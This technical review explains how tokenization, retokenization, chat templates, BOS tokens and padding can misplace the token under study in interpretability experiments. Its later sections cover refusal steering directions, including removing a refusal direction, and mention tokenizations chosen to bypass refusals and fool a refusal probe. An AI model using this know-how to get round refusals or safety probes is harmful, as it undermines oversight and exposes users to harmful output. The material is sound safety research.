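| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 66.3 |

A larger Chinese vocabulary does not prevent the problem. Llama 3's tokenizer has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan's has 45,131, but their rates are almost the same. Each misplaced boundary affects the words on both sides, so the share of affected words is probably higher than the share of misplaced boundaries. For Chinese, it could be anywhere from the rate in the table to twice that. The figures also depend on the programs that found the boundaries, and people do not always agree on where Chinese words begin and end.

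In an example from Xu and colleagues, 是一个 ("is a") consists of the words 是 and 一个 but is a single token in some tokenizers. If a researcher wants to patch 一个, containment returns no token and overlap returns one that also contains the verb 是. The German word "Eigelb" (egg yolk) combines "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), but the tokenizer in their example splits it into "E", "igel" (hedgehog) and "b". Overlap assigns "igel" to both halves, so an experiment that compares the effects of "Ei" and "gelb" would patch the same token in both conditions. Containment assigns "igel" to neither half, which leaves only "E" for "Ei" and "b" for "gelb".

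When a span starts or ends inside a token, the researcher has to either widen the span to whole tokens and report the result for the wider span, or leave the example out. Leaving examples out is simple for a few prompts but could bias a dataset. In Chinese, it would mostly remove words that often occur next to each other, because frequent sequences become tokens.

### A careful matching procedure

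*BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) is a training method that penalizes a language model for the specific tokens in which it states something false. A second model checks each answer against reference documents and quotes the wrong part, which might be "11.4%" in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024". The training code then has to find the tokens of that quotation in the original answer. A small error in this step would matter, because false tokens made up only 2.77% of an answer on average in a pilot study on financial questions. The same procedure would suit an interpretability experiment on a model's own output.

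The first phase finds the characters. It tries four kinds of search and moves to a looser one only if the stricter one fails:

1. Search for the exact quotation.
2. Ignore Markdown formatting, such as the asterisks around bold text.
3. Ignore differences in spaces and line breaks.
4. Ignore both, and also standardize the punctuation.

Whichever search succeeds, the code converts the match to character positions in the original answer, so later steps do not use the altered text. The exact search comes first because looser searches can match the wrong place. For example, if standardizing removed all punctuation, "11.4%" and "114" would become the same string. If "11.4%" occurs twice in an answer, even an exact match does not identify which one is wrong, so the code needs the surrounding claim to decide.

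The second phase finds the tokens. The model produced the answer as token IDs, which were then decoded into text. To get offsets, the code tokenizes that text again and compares the new IDs with the original ones. If they are identical, it uses the new offsets to select the tokens that overlap the stretch of text. If they differ, it discards the new offsets because they belong to a sequence the model never produced.

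Comparing character positions alone would not be enough. Zhang and Cao describe LoPT, a tokenizer that processes long texts in overlapping chunks and joins them where the tokens' character positions agree. They found a document on which it returned wrong token IDs even though the join met LoPT's condition for correctness.

When the IDs differ, Li and colleagues build a mapping from the original tokens. They decode the first token, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If $L_k$ is the length of the text decoded from the first $k$ tokens, the $k$-th token covers the characters from $L_{k-1}$ up to $L_k$. Suppose a model wrote "The quick brown" as "The", " qu", "ick" and " brown", although the tokenizer would have made " quick" a single token. The lengths are 3, 6, 9 and 15, so the offsets of " brown" are (9, 15). Counting from 0 and leaving out any BOS token, its position is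 3, whereas tokenizing the text again would give 2.

This method requires one decoding step per token, and characters that span several tokens need extra care. If "ü" spans two tokens, the text decoded through the first token typically ends in a one-character placeholder. Decoding through the second token replaces the placeholder with "ü", so the length stays the same. The first token therefore gets the whole letter, and the second gets equal start and end offsets, like the faulty Llama 3 offsets. The code can avoid this by waiting until the character is complete and then assigning it to all of its tokens.

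If the evaluator cannot reliably isolate the wrong part of a claim, Li and colleagues penalize the whole claim. This is reasonable in training because the wider penalty still covers the error. In a patching experiment, widening the span changes what the experiment measures, so it would be better to drop such examples and report how many there were.

An experiment on a prompt rarely needs the decoding step, because the researcher can take the token IDs and offsets from the same tokenizer call and give the model exactly those IDs.

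## When does the same text turn into different tokens?

Many experiments encode the same text more than once, and the tokens can differ even when the characters are identical. This can happen when a researcher encodes a prompt in pieces, reruns old code with a newer library, or saves a model's answer as text and encodes it again for analysis.

### Why encoding does not undo decoding

Decoding joins the tokens' text and discards the boundaries between them. Encoding has to choose boundaries again, and usually more than one choice is possible because byte-pair encoding keeps short tokens in the vocabulary after merging them into longer ones. With the small vocabulary from the first section, three sequences spell "hug": the single token "hug", "h" followed by "ug", and the three separate letters. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

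Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, call the sequence that the model's own tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization. All the others are non-canonical. Write $\tau$ for encoding and $\kappa$ for decoding. If the tokenizer preserves the text, then for any string $x$ and token sequence $t$,

$$\kappa(\tau(x)) = x, \qquad \text{but} \quad \tau(\kappa(t)) = t \ \text{ only if } t \text{ is canonical.}$$

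Models are pretrained on canonical sequences, but they generate text one token at a time and can produce non-canonical sequences. *ReTokSync* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model generates "any" and then "thing". Together they spell "anything", which the tokenizer encodes as one token. Retokenization, which means turning tokens into text and encoding that text again, therefore replaces the two tokens with one.

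Suppose this happens in the sentence "There is not anything in the box", where every other word is a single token:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | There | is | not | any | thing | in | the | box |
| Re-encoded | There | is | not | anything | in | the | box | |

Every token after the merge moves one position to the left. A researcher who finds "in" at position 5 of the generated sequence and then reads position 5 of the re-encoded one gets "the". *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) deals with the same shift in a method that hides an identifying code in a model's text, one bit per token. If re-encoding adds or removes one token, every later bit is in the wrong place.

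### Encoding a prompt in pieces

Researchers sometimes encode a prompt in pieces to save computing time. In *I blame the tokenizer*, Quarel (2024) was extending a study that claimed Llama 2 models "think in English" when they translate between other languages. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which word the model would predict at that point. Quarel's prompts all began with the same French–German word pairs and differed only in the last French word. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the model could process the shared beginning once and run all the endings as a batch.

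Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space to the start of every string. Each ending was a separate string, so each one gained a space that would fall in the middle of the full prompt. Deleting the first token does not reliably remove this space, because the space is sometimes part of the first word's token. Quarel worked around this by putting a globe emoji in front of each ending. The emoji is a single token, and no other token in the vocabulary contains it, so the tokenizer always returns a space, the emoji and then the correct tokens for the ending. The code can then cut off the first two tokens.

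Quarel describes a demonstrated fault in a tool but reports no false finding. If the extra space had gone unnoticed, the code would still have read the last token of each prompt, but the prompt would have had two spaces before the French word instead of one. Llama 3's tokenizer does not add this space.

A similar error can occur when a researcher encodes the start of a prompt to find the position of a later token. To find "Alex" in "Her name was Alex Hart.", one might encode "Her name was " and use the number of tokens as the index. GPT-2's tokenizer makes the final space a separate token, so the count is 4. In the full sentence, that space is part of " Alex", which is at position 3 (counting from 0), and position 4 is " Hart". Leaving out the final space gives the correct count. This example is constructed from how the tokenizer treats spaces.

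Pieces can also merge where they meet, as "pipe" and "line" did in the previous section. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens when a calculator inserts its results into a model's text. They encoded 1,301 worked solutions to school maths problems, each as a whole and in segments. The tokens differed at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. In all 19 cases, encoding the whole text merged the "=" that ended the model's segment with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

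The right method depends on how the model's input was encoded. If the model received the calculator's output as separately encoded tokens, the analysis should encode it separately too. If the whole text was encoded at once, encoding the segments separately gives the wrong token sequence.

### Library updates

A tokenizer can also produce different tokens after an update to the library that runs it. With version 0.19.0 of Hugging Face's tokenizers library, the Llama 3 8B tokenizer splits " Arthropoda", the name of the group that includes insects and spiders, into " Ar", "throp" and "oda". With version 0.19.1, it returns a single token. That token was already in the vocabulary, but the older version did not reach it by merging. This difference would be expected if only the newer version applied `ignore_merges`, the vocabulary shortcut from the previous section. The newer tokenization is probably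 the one used in the model's training.

Suppose a researcher studies the sentence "The group Arthropoda includes insects", in which every word except "Arthropoda" is one token. Under version 0.19.0, the last piece of "Arthropoda" is at position 4. Under version 0.19.1, position 4 is " insects". If the researcher stored the index and reran the experiment after the update, they would patch two words too far to the right. Printing the decoded prompt would not reveal the problem, because both versions give the same text.

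Finding the position again corrects the index, but the old and new results for early layers may still differ. A model needs several layers to combine the pieces of a split word, which is unnecessary when the word is a single token.

This tool fault has been demonstrated, but it is not known to have caused a false finding. A researcher who went back to version 0.19.0 to avoid the faulty Llama 3 offsets described in the previous section would probably get correct offsets for the wrong tokens.

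### Re-encoding a model's own output

Researchers who study what a model writes often save its generated answers as text, then later run the model over that text to record its activations. If the model generated a non-canonical token sequence, re-encoding the same text produces different tokens from the ones it generated. Rebuilding a conversation from its messages can also change the text itself.

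Dong and Qin measured how often this happens in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Some training systems save the answers as text and encode them again before updating the model, while others, such as the one in *ProRL Agent* (2026), pass on the original token IDs. Dong and Qin sampled eight answers to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 answers for each model and setting. They used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and restricted sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Answers could be up to 24 tokens long for three-digit addition and up to 200 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of answers whose tokens changed:

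| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.20 | 4.05 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In every setting, re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of the tokens. The figures exclude a few answers that either ended partway through a character or spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens, which the tokenizer re-encoded as the special token.

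Dong and Qin found 274 separate stretches of changed tokens:

- **Merges (201):** re-encoding produced fewer tokens, as with "anything".
- **Moved boundaries (65):** the number of tokens stayed the same, as when "H" and "AVING" become "HAV" and "ING".
- **Splits (8):** re-encoding produced more tokens.

Merges greatly outnumber splits, so the shifts usually add up along a text, and an index from the generated sequence lands further and further to the right of its intended token. Moved boundaries don't change the number of tokens, so later indices stay correct, but comparing the lengths of the two sequences would not reveal them.

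Looking for neighbouring tokens that together form a token in the vocabulary is an unreliable way to predict these changes. Byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order, so a letter may already have merged with a different neighbour. When Dong and Qin tried this test, it flagged 1,135 answers, but only 168 of them had changed. It also missed 51 of the 219 answers that had changed.

### How a small token rate becomes a large text rate

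Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, found much higher rates. Steganography hides a message in the model's choice of tokens, so the recipient must recover the exact tokens the sender generated. For each of three models and five text lengths, Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts at a temperature of 1.0, each continuing the first ten words or characters of a web page.

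Few tokens changed, but many texts contained at least one change. Let $r$ be the probability that a given token changes and $n$ the number of tokens in a text. If changes are independent of each other, all $n$ tokens stay the same with probability $(1-r)^n$, so the probability of at least one change is

$$P(\text{text changes}) = 1 - (1-r)^n.$$

For Llama 2 at 200 tokens, Yan and Murawaki measured a token rate of 0.228%. The formula gives $1 - 0.99772^{200}$, or 36.7%, and the measured text rate was 33.6%. The table compares the two for all three models, with the formula applied to each measured token rate:

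| Model and language | Tokens in text | Tokens changed (%) | Texts changed (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English | 25 | 0.176 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| | 200 | 0.228 | 33.6 | 36.7 |
| | 400 | 0.223 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Swallow 7B, Japanese | 25 | 0.242 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| | 200 | 0.157 | 15.5 | 27.0 |
| | 400 | 0.186 | 34.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese | 25 | 0.558 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| | 200 | 0.400 | 39.4 | 55.1 |
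| | 400 | 0.467 | 66.4 | 84.6 |

The formula always overestimates the text rate because changes are not independent. A merge replaces two neighbouring tokens at once, so the changed tokens are concentrated in fewer texts than the formula assumes. The formula is still a useful upper estimate and explains why the text rate rises steeply with length while the token rate stays roughly level. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where fewer than 1% of tokens triggered a change but the share of affected texts rose with length.

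The Llama 2 figures partly reflect a different problem. The model sometimes generated the special token for the start or end of a text and then kept generating. Yan and Murawaki's settings left special tokens out of the decoded text, so they were missing when the text was encoded again. Dong and Qin avoid this by cutting each answer at its first special token.

That does not explain why 39.4% of Qwen2.5's texts changed in one study and at most 5.2% in the other, although the maximum lengths were similar. The sampling method is a likely factor. Yan and Murawaki looked at the 64 most likely next tokens at each step and found that those that would cause a change are less probable than average. In Llama 2, they make up 1.5% of these candidates but only 0.18% of their total probability. Restricting sampling to likely tokens, as Dong and Qin did, should therefore prevent some changes. But the studies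 also used different languages, tasks and model sizes, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

### What this does to studies of reasoning traces

Length matters most for reasoning traces, the often very long texts that models write before giving a final answer. We can make a rough estimate by treating a 10,000-token trace as 50 stretches of 200 tokens and assuming that each stretch changes independently, as often as one of Dong and Qin's GSM8K answers. At the rate for Qwen3 8B without a chat template, about 2% of traces would contain a change. At the rate for Qwen2.5 0.5B in the chat format, 93% would. These figures are extrapolations, but they show that researchers can't assume the problem is negligible without measuring it for their model.

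Before the first changed token, the activations match those from when the model wrote the text, because they don't depend on later tokens. From that token on, the model processes a different sequence, so the researcher analyses activations that did not produce the text. If the researcher also uses indices from the original sequence, a single merge at a random place in the trace makes half of them, on average, point to the wrong token. A change in 0.08% of tokens can therefore affect a much larger share of the measurements.

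If the indices are correct, the effect of a single change is usually small, but it can be large. Wolf and colleagues took twenty sentences, split one token at a time into two, and measured how this changed the probability that OLMo 2 7B gave to a chosen continuation. Over 526 possible splits, the median split lowered the probability by about 10%. For 39% of splits the probability went up, and in the most extreme case it fell to about a fiftieth of its original value. These results are relevant to re-encoded text because its most common change is a merge, which reverses a split. However, they tried every available split, including many that a model would rarely generate.

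Gradients are sensitive to tokenization too. When Dong and Qin split one random token in each addition answer, about one token in 25, the gradient of the training loss changed 0.43 times as much as when they replaced the whole batch of answers with another. They took gradients with respect to the model's parameters rather than its activations, and split a far larger share of tokens than re-encoding changed in their audit. The result suggests that tokenization could affect attribution patching, but does not show by how much.

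The largest effects come from tokenizations chosen deliberately. Wolf and colleagues found that tokenizations selected to bypass a model's refusal of harmful requests also make a refusal probe less accurate. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, report that facts edited or removed from a model can return under another tokenization. To test whether a result depends on the tokenization, researchers can vary it at random. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, select each token for re-splitting with a fixed probability, then choose at random among all the valid ways to split it. They re-split only the task text, so the markers around the prompt stay intact.

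Re-encoding can also produce misleading results in studies that use token probabilities, for instance to find where in a trace the model was uncertain. In an example from Yan and Murawaki, Llama 2 generated "eye" and "q", with a combined probability of about 2 in 100 million. The tokenizer re-encoded the text as "e", "y" and "eq", which the model gives a combined probability about 20 billion times lower. A researcher working from the saved text could mistake this lower probability for a sign that the model did something very unexpected. This risk is plausible, but no one has reported such a mistake in a published study.

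Cutting a trace short, for example to see what the model would have answered at that point, can also change its tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B, some generated tokens would have caused a change if the text had stopped there, but 88% of them no longer did so by the end of the text. Many were parts of a character that the next token completed. If a researcher cuts the trace in the middle of such a character and saves it as text, decoding replaces the unfinished character with a placeholder, and the model continues from a different text.

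## How do chat templates, special tokens and padding move the token under study?

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like other language models of its kind. Its developers fine-tune it on conversations in a fixed format, and the chat template puts each new conversation into that format. Mistral AI illustrates this with a simple template that starts each line with "User:" or "Assistant:", but most real templates use special tokens instead. The template adds these tokens to the researcher's message, and they take up positions before and after it.

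### One message, before and after rendering

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) use the harmless instruction "Name five factors that influence learning." in *COSMIC*, a study of how models refuse requests. Llama 3's tokenizer turns it into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. In the Llama 3 chat format, without any system text, there are 17:

| Token | Position in plain text | Position after rendering | Counted from the end |
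|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | | 0 | −17 |
| start-of-header marker | | 1 | −16 |
| "user" | | 2 | −15 |
| end-of-header marker | | 3 | −14 |
| blank line | | 4 | −13 |
| "Name" | 0 | 5 | −12 |
| " five" | 1 | 6 | −11 |
| " factors" | 2 | 7 | −10 |
| " that" | 3 | 8 | −9 |
| " influence" | 4 | 9 | −8 |
| " learning" | 5 | 10 | −7 |
| full stop | 6 | 11 | −6 |
| end-of-turn marker | | 12 | −5 |
| start-of-header marker | | 13 | −4 |
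| "assistant" | | 14 | −3 |
| end-of-header marker | | 15 | −2 |
| blank line | | 16 | −1 |

Positions 1 to 4 are the role marker for the user's turn, and positions 13 to 16 are the generation prompt. If the code leaves out the generation prompt, the sequence ends at position 12.

In Python, negative indices count from the end, so −1 is the last token. Anything the template adds before the message changes the message tokens' positive indices but not their negative ones, while anything it adds after the message changes only the negative ones.

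A template may also add a system message that the researcher did not write. In *two BOS token id is right?*, the user hpsun posted a Llama 3.1 prompt that opens with a system turn giving December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff and 26 July 2024 as today's date. This turn is about 25 tokens long, so it would move "Name" from position 5 to about position 30. A template that inserted the real date would also give the model slightly different text every day.

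Some templates, such as the one in *apply_chat_template method not working correctly for llama 3 tokenizer*, trim spaces and line breaks from both ends of a message. If the message started with a line break, offsets calculated from the original message are then one character too high. Trimming can also change the message's last token. In the bug report *... is added twice by the preprocessor*, a user printed the token IDs of a rendered request for a haiku. The request ends in a colon and a space, and the space is a separate token just before the end-of-turn marker. If the template had trimmed the message, the colon would have been the last token of the instruction.

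White space can also disappear in the tokenizer. *Tokenization Gotchas*, a guide to such problems, uses a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B to encode "Ok", a line break and a marker that opens a turn. Encoding the marker separately gives three tokens, but encoding the whole string gives two because the line break is lost, which moves the marker and everything after it one position to the left. In the guide's Llama 2 example, the number of tokens stays the same, but the bracket that opens the user's turn has a different token ID depending on whether it is encoded separately from the BOS token or in the same string.

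### Which token is the last one?

Many experiments read "the last token", because it is the only position that can attend to the whole prompt. In a chat prompt, the phrase could mean the last token of the instruction or the last token of the template. The distance between them depends on the model and the settings:

| Format | Tokens after the instruction | Last instruction token | Token at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
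| Plain text | 0 | −1 | the full stop |
| Llama 3, no generation prompt | 1 | −2 | end-of-turn marker |
| Llama 3, with generation prompt | 5 | −6 | blank line |
| Qwen, with generation prompt | 5 | −6 | line break |
| Llama 2 | 4 | −5 | closing bracket |

Llama 2's template marks the end of an instruction with `[/INST]`, which the tokenizer splits into four ordinary tokens instead of treating as one special token. The template listed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) also has a space after the closing bracket, which would become a fifth token. Two researchers who both read position −1 in the same model may therefore be reading different tokens if only one of them includes the space.

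Suppose a researcher develops an experiment on Llama 3, where position −6 is the last token of the instruction, and then runs it on Llama 2 without the extra space, where position −6 is the second-to-last token. For the example instruction, the researcher would read the full stop in Llama 3 and "learning" in Llama 2, and might mistake the effect of reading different tokens for a difference between the models.

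### Two BOS tokens, or none

The Llama 3 template puts a BOS token at the start of the rendered prompt. If the code renders the prompt as text and then calls the tokenizer with its default settings, the tokenizer may add another. In the haiku example, the first two of the 29 token IDs are both 128000, Llama 3's BOS ID. hpsun found the same pair at positions 0 and 1. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, but they had rendered and tokenized the messages in a single call, which gives one BOS token.

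*duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, by irvingjr, describes the same fault for a model outside the Llama family. The template adds the BOS token, and the tokenizer is configured to add one too. irvingjr notes that a popular fine-tuning tool also tokenizes with this setting. Some fine-tuned models may therefore have learned from prompts with two BOS tokens, and for those models it is not obvious whether an experiment should use one or two.

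In the example instruction, a second BOS token moves "learning" from position 10 to 11, so an index found with one BOS token now selects "influence". Negative indices stay correct. If both the source and target runs have the extra token, their words still line up, so patching gives a sensible curve for the wrong word.

Activations at position 0 are often abnormally large, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) excludes the BOS token for this reason. Code that excludes only position 0 would leave the second BOS token in.

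To avoid the duplicate, Hugging Face recommends rendering and tokenizing in one call, or turning off the tokenizer's own special tokens when the template has already added them. Duplicates can make a model perform worse, according to the same guide, but according to a reply to the haiku report, the extra token doesn't seem to affect quality much. A small effect on quality makes the fault harder to notice in an interpretability experiment, because the model's answers still look normal while the indices are wrong.

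Some software reports the problem. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, warned a user in *about bos token* that the prompt began with two BOS tokens.

The opposite problem is a missing BOS token. In *Tokenizer BOS behavior is inconsistent with Llama 3.1*, dzhulgakov encoded "hello" with two tokenizers. The Llama 3.1 8B tokenizer returned 128000 (the BOS token) and 15339 ("hello"), but the Llama 3.2 1B tokenizer returned only 15339. Code that removes the first token to strip the BOS token would work on the first model but delete "hello" on the second.

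The pattern is reversed for chat prompts. If the code renders a prompt as text and passes it to both tokenizers, the Llama 3.1 tokenizer adds a second BOS token, while the Llama 3.2 tokenizer correctly leaves only one. When comparing the two models, a fixed position would then be off by one token in Llama 3.1. According to a reply in the thread, a change to the 3.2 tokenizer should fix the inconsistency, so the result may also depend on when the researcher downloaded the tokenizer files.

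These are demonstrated tool faults, but none of the users connected them to a false research finding.

### Masks over the assistant's answer

Researchers who study a model's answers need to separate them from the rest of the conversation. Hugging Face's software can return an assistant mask, a list that marks each token of the assistant's messages with a 1 and every other token with a 0. Researchers might then train a probe only on the tokens marked 1, or average the activations over them.

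For Llama 3.1 8B, this mask contained only zeros, as sirluk reported in *apply_chat_template method not working correctly for llama 3 tokenizer*. The same code gave a correct mask for Llama 2. The faulty Llama 3 offsets described earlier probably caused the error.

When the mask selects no tokens, the result depends on the researcher's code. A patching loop returns an effect of zero. An average over no tokens is zero divided by zero, which most numerical software returns as "not a number", so the error is easy to notice. But if the code multiplies the activations by the mask and divides by the full length of the conversation, every conversation gets the same vector of zeros, and a probe trained on these vectors can do no better than chance. The researcher might conclude that the model's answers don't contain the property.

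A working mask also reflects choices made in writing the template. In sirluk's template, the mask covers the end-of-text token after each answer but not the line that introduces the assistant. An average over this mask therefore includes one token that isn't part of the answer's text, and for a one-word answer that token could be half of the average.

### Padding

The side on which the code pads the shorter prompts in a batch decides which indices stay correct. Take the prompts "The sky is" and "The old red car is", with one token per word and no BOS token:

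| Batch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding, first prompt | The | sky | is | pad | pad |
| Right padding, second prompt | The | old | red | car | is |
| Left padding, first prompt | pad | pad | The | sky | is |
| Left padding, second prompt | The | old | red | car | is |

With left padding, index −1 selects "is" in both prompts. With right padding, it selects a padding token in the first prompt. Indices that count from the start have the opposite problem. In the first prompt, position 1 is "sky" with right padding but a padding token with left padding.

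Let $n$ be the number of tokens in a prompt before padding and $T$ the length of the batch. A token at position $k$ of the original prompt moves to

$$k_{\text{right}} = k, \qquad k_{\text{left}} = k + (T - n).$$

The last real token is therefore at $n-1$ with right padding and at $T-1$ with left padding. Researchers often find it by summing the attention mask, which has a 1 for each real token, and subtracting 1. This gives $n-1$, which is correct only for right padding. In the left-padded version of "The sky is", this method gives position 2, which holds "The".

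These mistakes affect only the shorter prompts in a batch, because the longest has no padding, so a test on a single prompt would not reveal them. The results would also depend on which prompts were in the same batch.

A padding token on the right can attend to the text before it, although the real tokens can't attend to the padding. The vector at position 4 of the first right-padded prompt can therefore contain information about the sky. A probe that reads this position may do better than chance, and the researcher could conclude that the model represents the information weakly, when the probe is only reading it poorly from a padding token. A padding token on the left has no text before it, so its vector can't depend on the prompt.

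Patching a masked padding token has no effect on the real tokens. But if the code uses index −1 both for the patch and for the output score, right padding makes it patch a padding token and measure the model's prediction after that same token. A patch in a late layer could have a large effect on that prediction, but it would have none on the prediction after "is".

The padding examples are constructed, and the errors are plausible but not documented. Left padding also moves the BOS token, so code that excludes position 0 would exclude a padding token in padded prompts and the BOS token only in unpadded ones.

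### Harmfulness at one position, refusal at another

Even with correct indexing, researchers must choose between the end of the instruction and the end of the template. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two positions can support different conclusions about a model. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

They sorted instructions into four groups by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. Most models refuse most harmful instructions, so harmfulness and refusal usually go together. The informative groups are the two exceptions, harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

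For each position and layer, they calculated the centre of the vectors for refused harmful instructions, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$, and for accepted harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{AH}}$. They then checked which centre the exceptions were closer to. One of their scores for a vector $h$ is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}}),$$

where cos is the cosine similarity. A higher score means that the vector is more like those of refused harmful instructions. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

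| Group | Closer centre at the last instruction token | Closer centre at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Vectors at the last instruction token cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token (position −1) cluster by what the model goes on to do. A researcher who used only typical examples to train a probe for harmful requests at −1 might therefore have built a probe that detects refusal.

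The pattern for harmfulness also depends on the exact token position. The post version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports the same score, averaged over the middle layers, for every template token after the instruction and for three tokens before them. The score placed both groups of exceptions on the correct side in all three models only at the last instruction token. An index off by one in either direction would have missed the pattern in at least one model.

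The post acknowledges another possible explanation for the grouping. The model may misclassify some requests, so that the last template token also represents harmfulness, but incorrectly. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests. But the two directions are quite different, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

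They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers:

| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | add refusal direction | No |

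The third row is weak evidence by itself because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request but also a word that a model might use to refuse. The last row is more informative. If the refusal direction made the model represent a request as more harmful, adding it to a harmful request should leave the answer at "Certainly". Instead the answer changes to "No", which suggests that the direction promotes refusal words regardless of how harmful the model represents the request to be.

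The last instruction token is also useful for detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report that a classifier based on Qwen2's vectors at that token reached 75% accuracy on harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

### What happens when the template tokens are missing?

Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions because they had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. This suggests that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens. Yeo and colleagues saw the same drop in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but attributed it to the input being unlike anything in the models' chat training, and not necessarily to the loss of refusal signals. A model may fail to refuse an abnormal prompt simply because it no longer treats the prompt as a request to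 answer.

Yeo and colleagues therefore looked at the activations as well as the answers. They used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation vector into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features that affect refusal were most active on the chat tokens at the end of the prompt, and their activity fell sharply in both models without those tokens. This supports the view that refusal signals are strongest on those tokens, which the drop in refusals alone would not have shown.

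They also separated features tied to specific kinds of harm from features common to all kinds, which they interpreted as refusal features. Suppressing the harm features throughout the prompt reduced the activity of the refusal features at the final chat tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. This is consistent with the model first detecting harm in the user's words and then building up the refusal signal at the template tokens.

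The division between positions is not complete, however. Yeo and colleagues found that harm features can also be strongly active on the final chat tokens. Zhao and colleagues' results show which property best explains the grouping at each position, but a vector can contain other information too. *HARC* (2026), a later fine-tuning method, links the harmfulness and refusal directions at positions in both the prompt and the response.

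### Choosing a template position for steering

Template tokens are convenient for calculating steering directions because they are the same in every prompt. In the Llama 3 format, the token at position −1 is always a blank line, so any difference between two prompts' vectors there must come from earlier text. The last instruction token, by contrast, may be a full stop in one prompt and a question mark in another. If harmful and harmless examples differ in punctuation, the difference between their average vectors at that token will partly reflect the punctuation.

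Siu and colleagues searched the last five positions of the prompt. In the Llama 3 format, these are the end-of-turn marker and the four tokens of the generation prompt. At each position $i$ and layer $l$, they averaged the vectors of 180 harmful and 180 harmless instructions and took the difference:

$$r_{i,l} = \bar{x}_{i,l}^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{i,l}^{\,\text{harmless}}.$$

A model with 32 layers therefore has 160 candidate directions. Earlier methods choose among them by looking for refusal words in the model's output. *COSMIC* compares activations instead. It adds each candidate to the activations for harmless prompts and measures how similar they become to those for harmful prompts. It then removes the candidate from the activations for harmful prompts and measures how similar they become to those for harmless prompts. It selects the candidate with the highest total similarity.

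Siu and colleagues tried this with two kinds of steering. Linear steering removes the direction completely, while affine steering leaves the amount that is normal for harmless prompts. The table shows the chosen position, followed by the layer:

| Model | Chosen from output words, linear | *COSMIC*, linear | *COSMIC*, affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5, layer 25 | −5, layer 25 | −1, layer 32 |
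| Llama 3.1 8B | −5, layer 11 | −5, layer 10 | −2, layer 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5, layer 12 | −1, layer 11 | −1, layer 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3, layer 50 | −3, layer 49 | −1, layer 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1, layer 15 | −1, layer 15 | −4, layer 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none found | −4, layer 0 | −2, layer 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1, layer 23 | −2, layer 23 | −2, layer 24 |
| Gemma 7B | −1, layer 14 | −4, layer 14 | −1, layer 18 |

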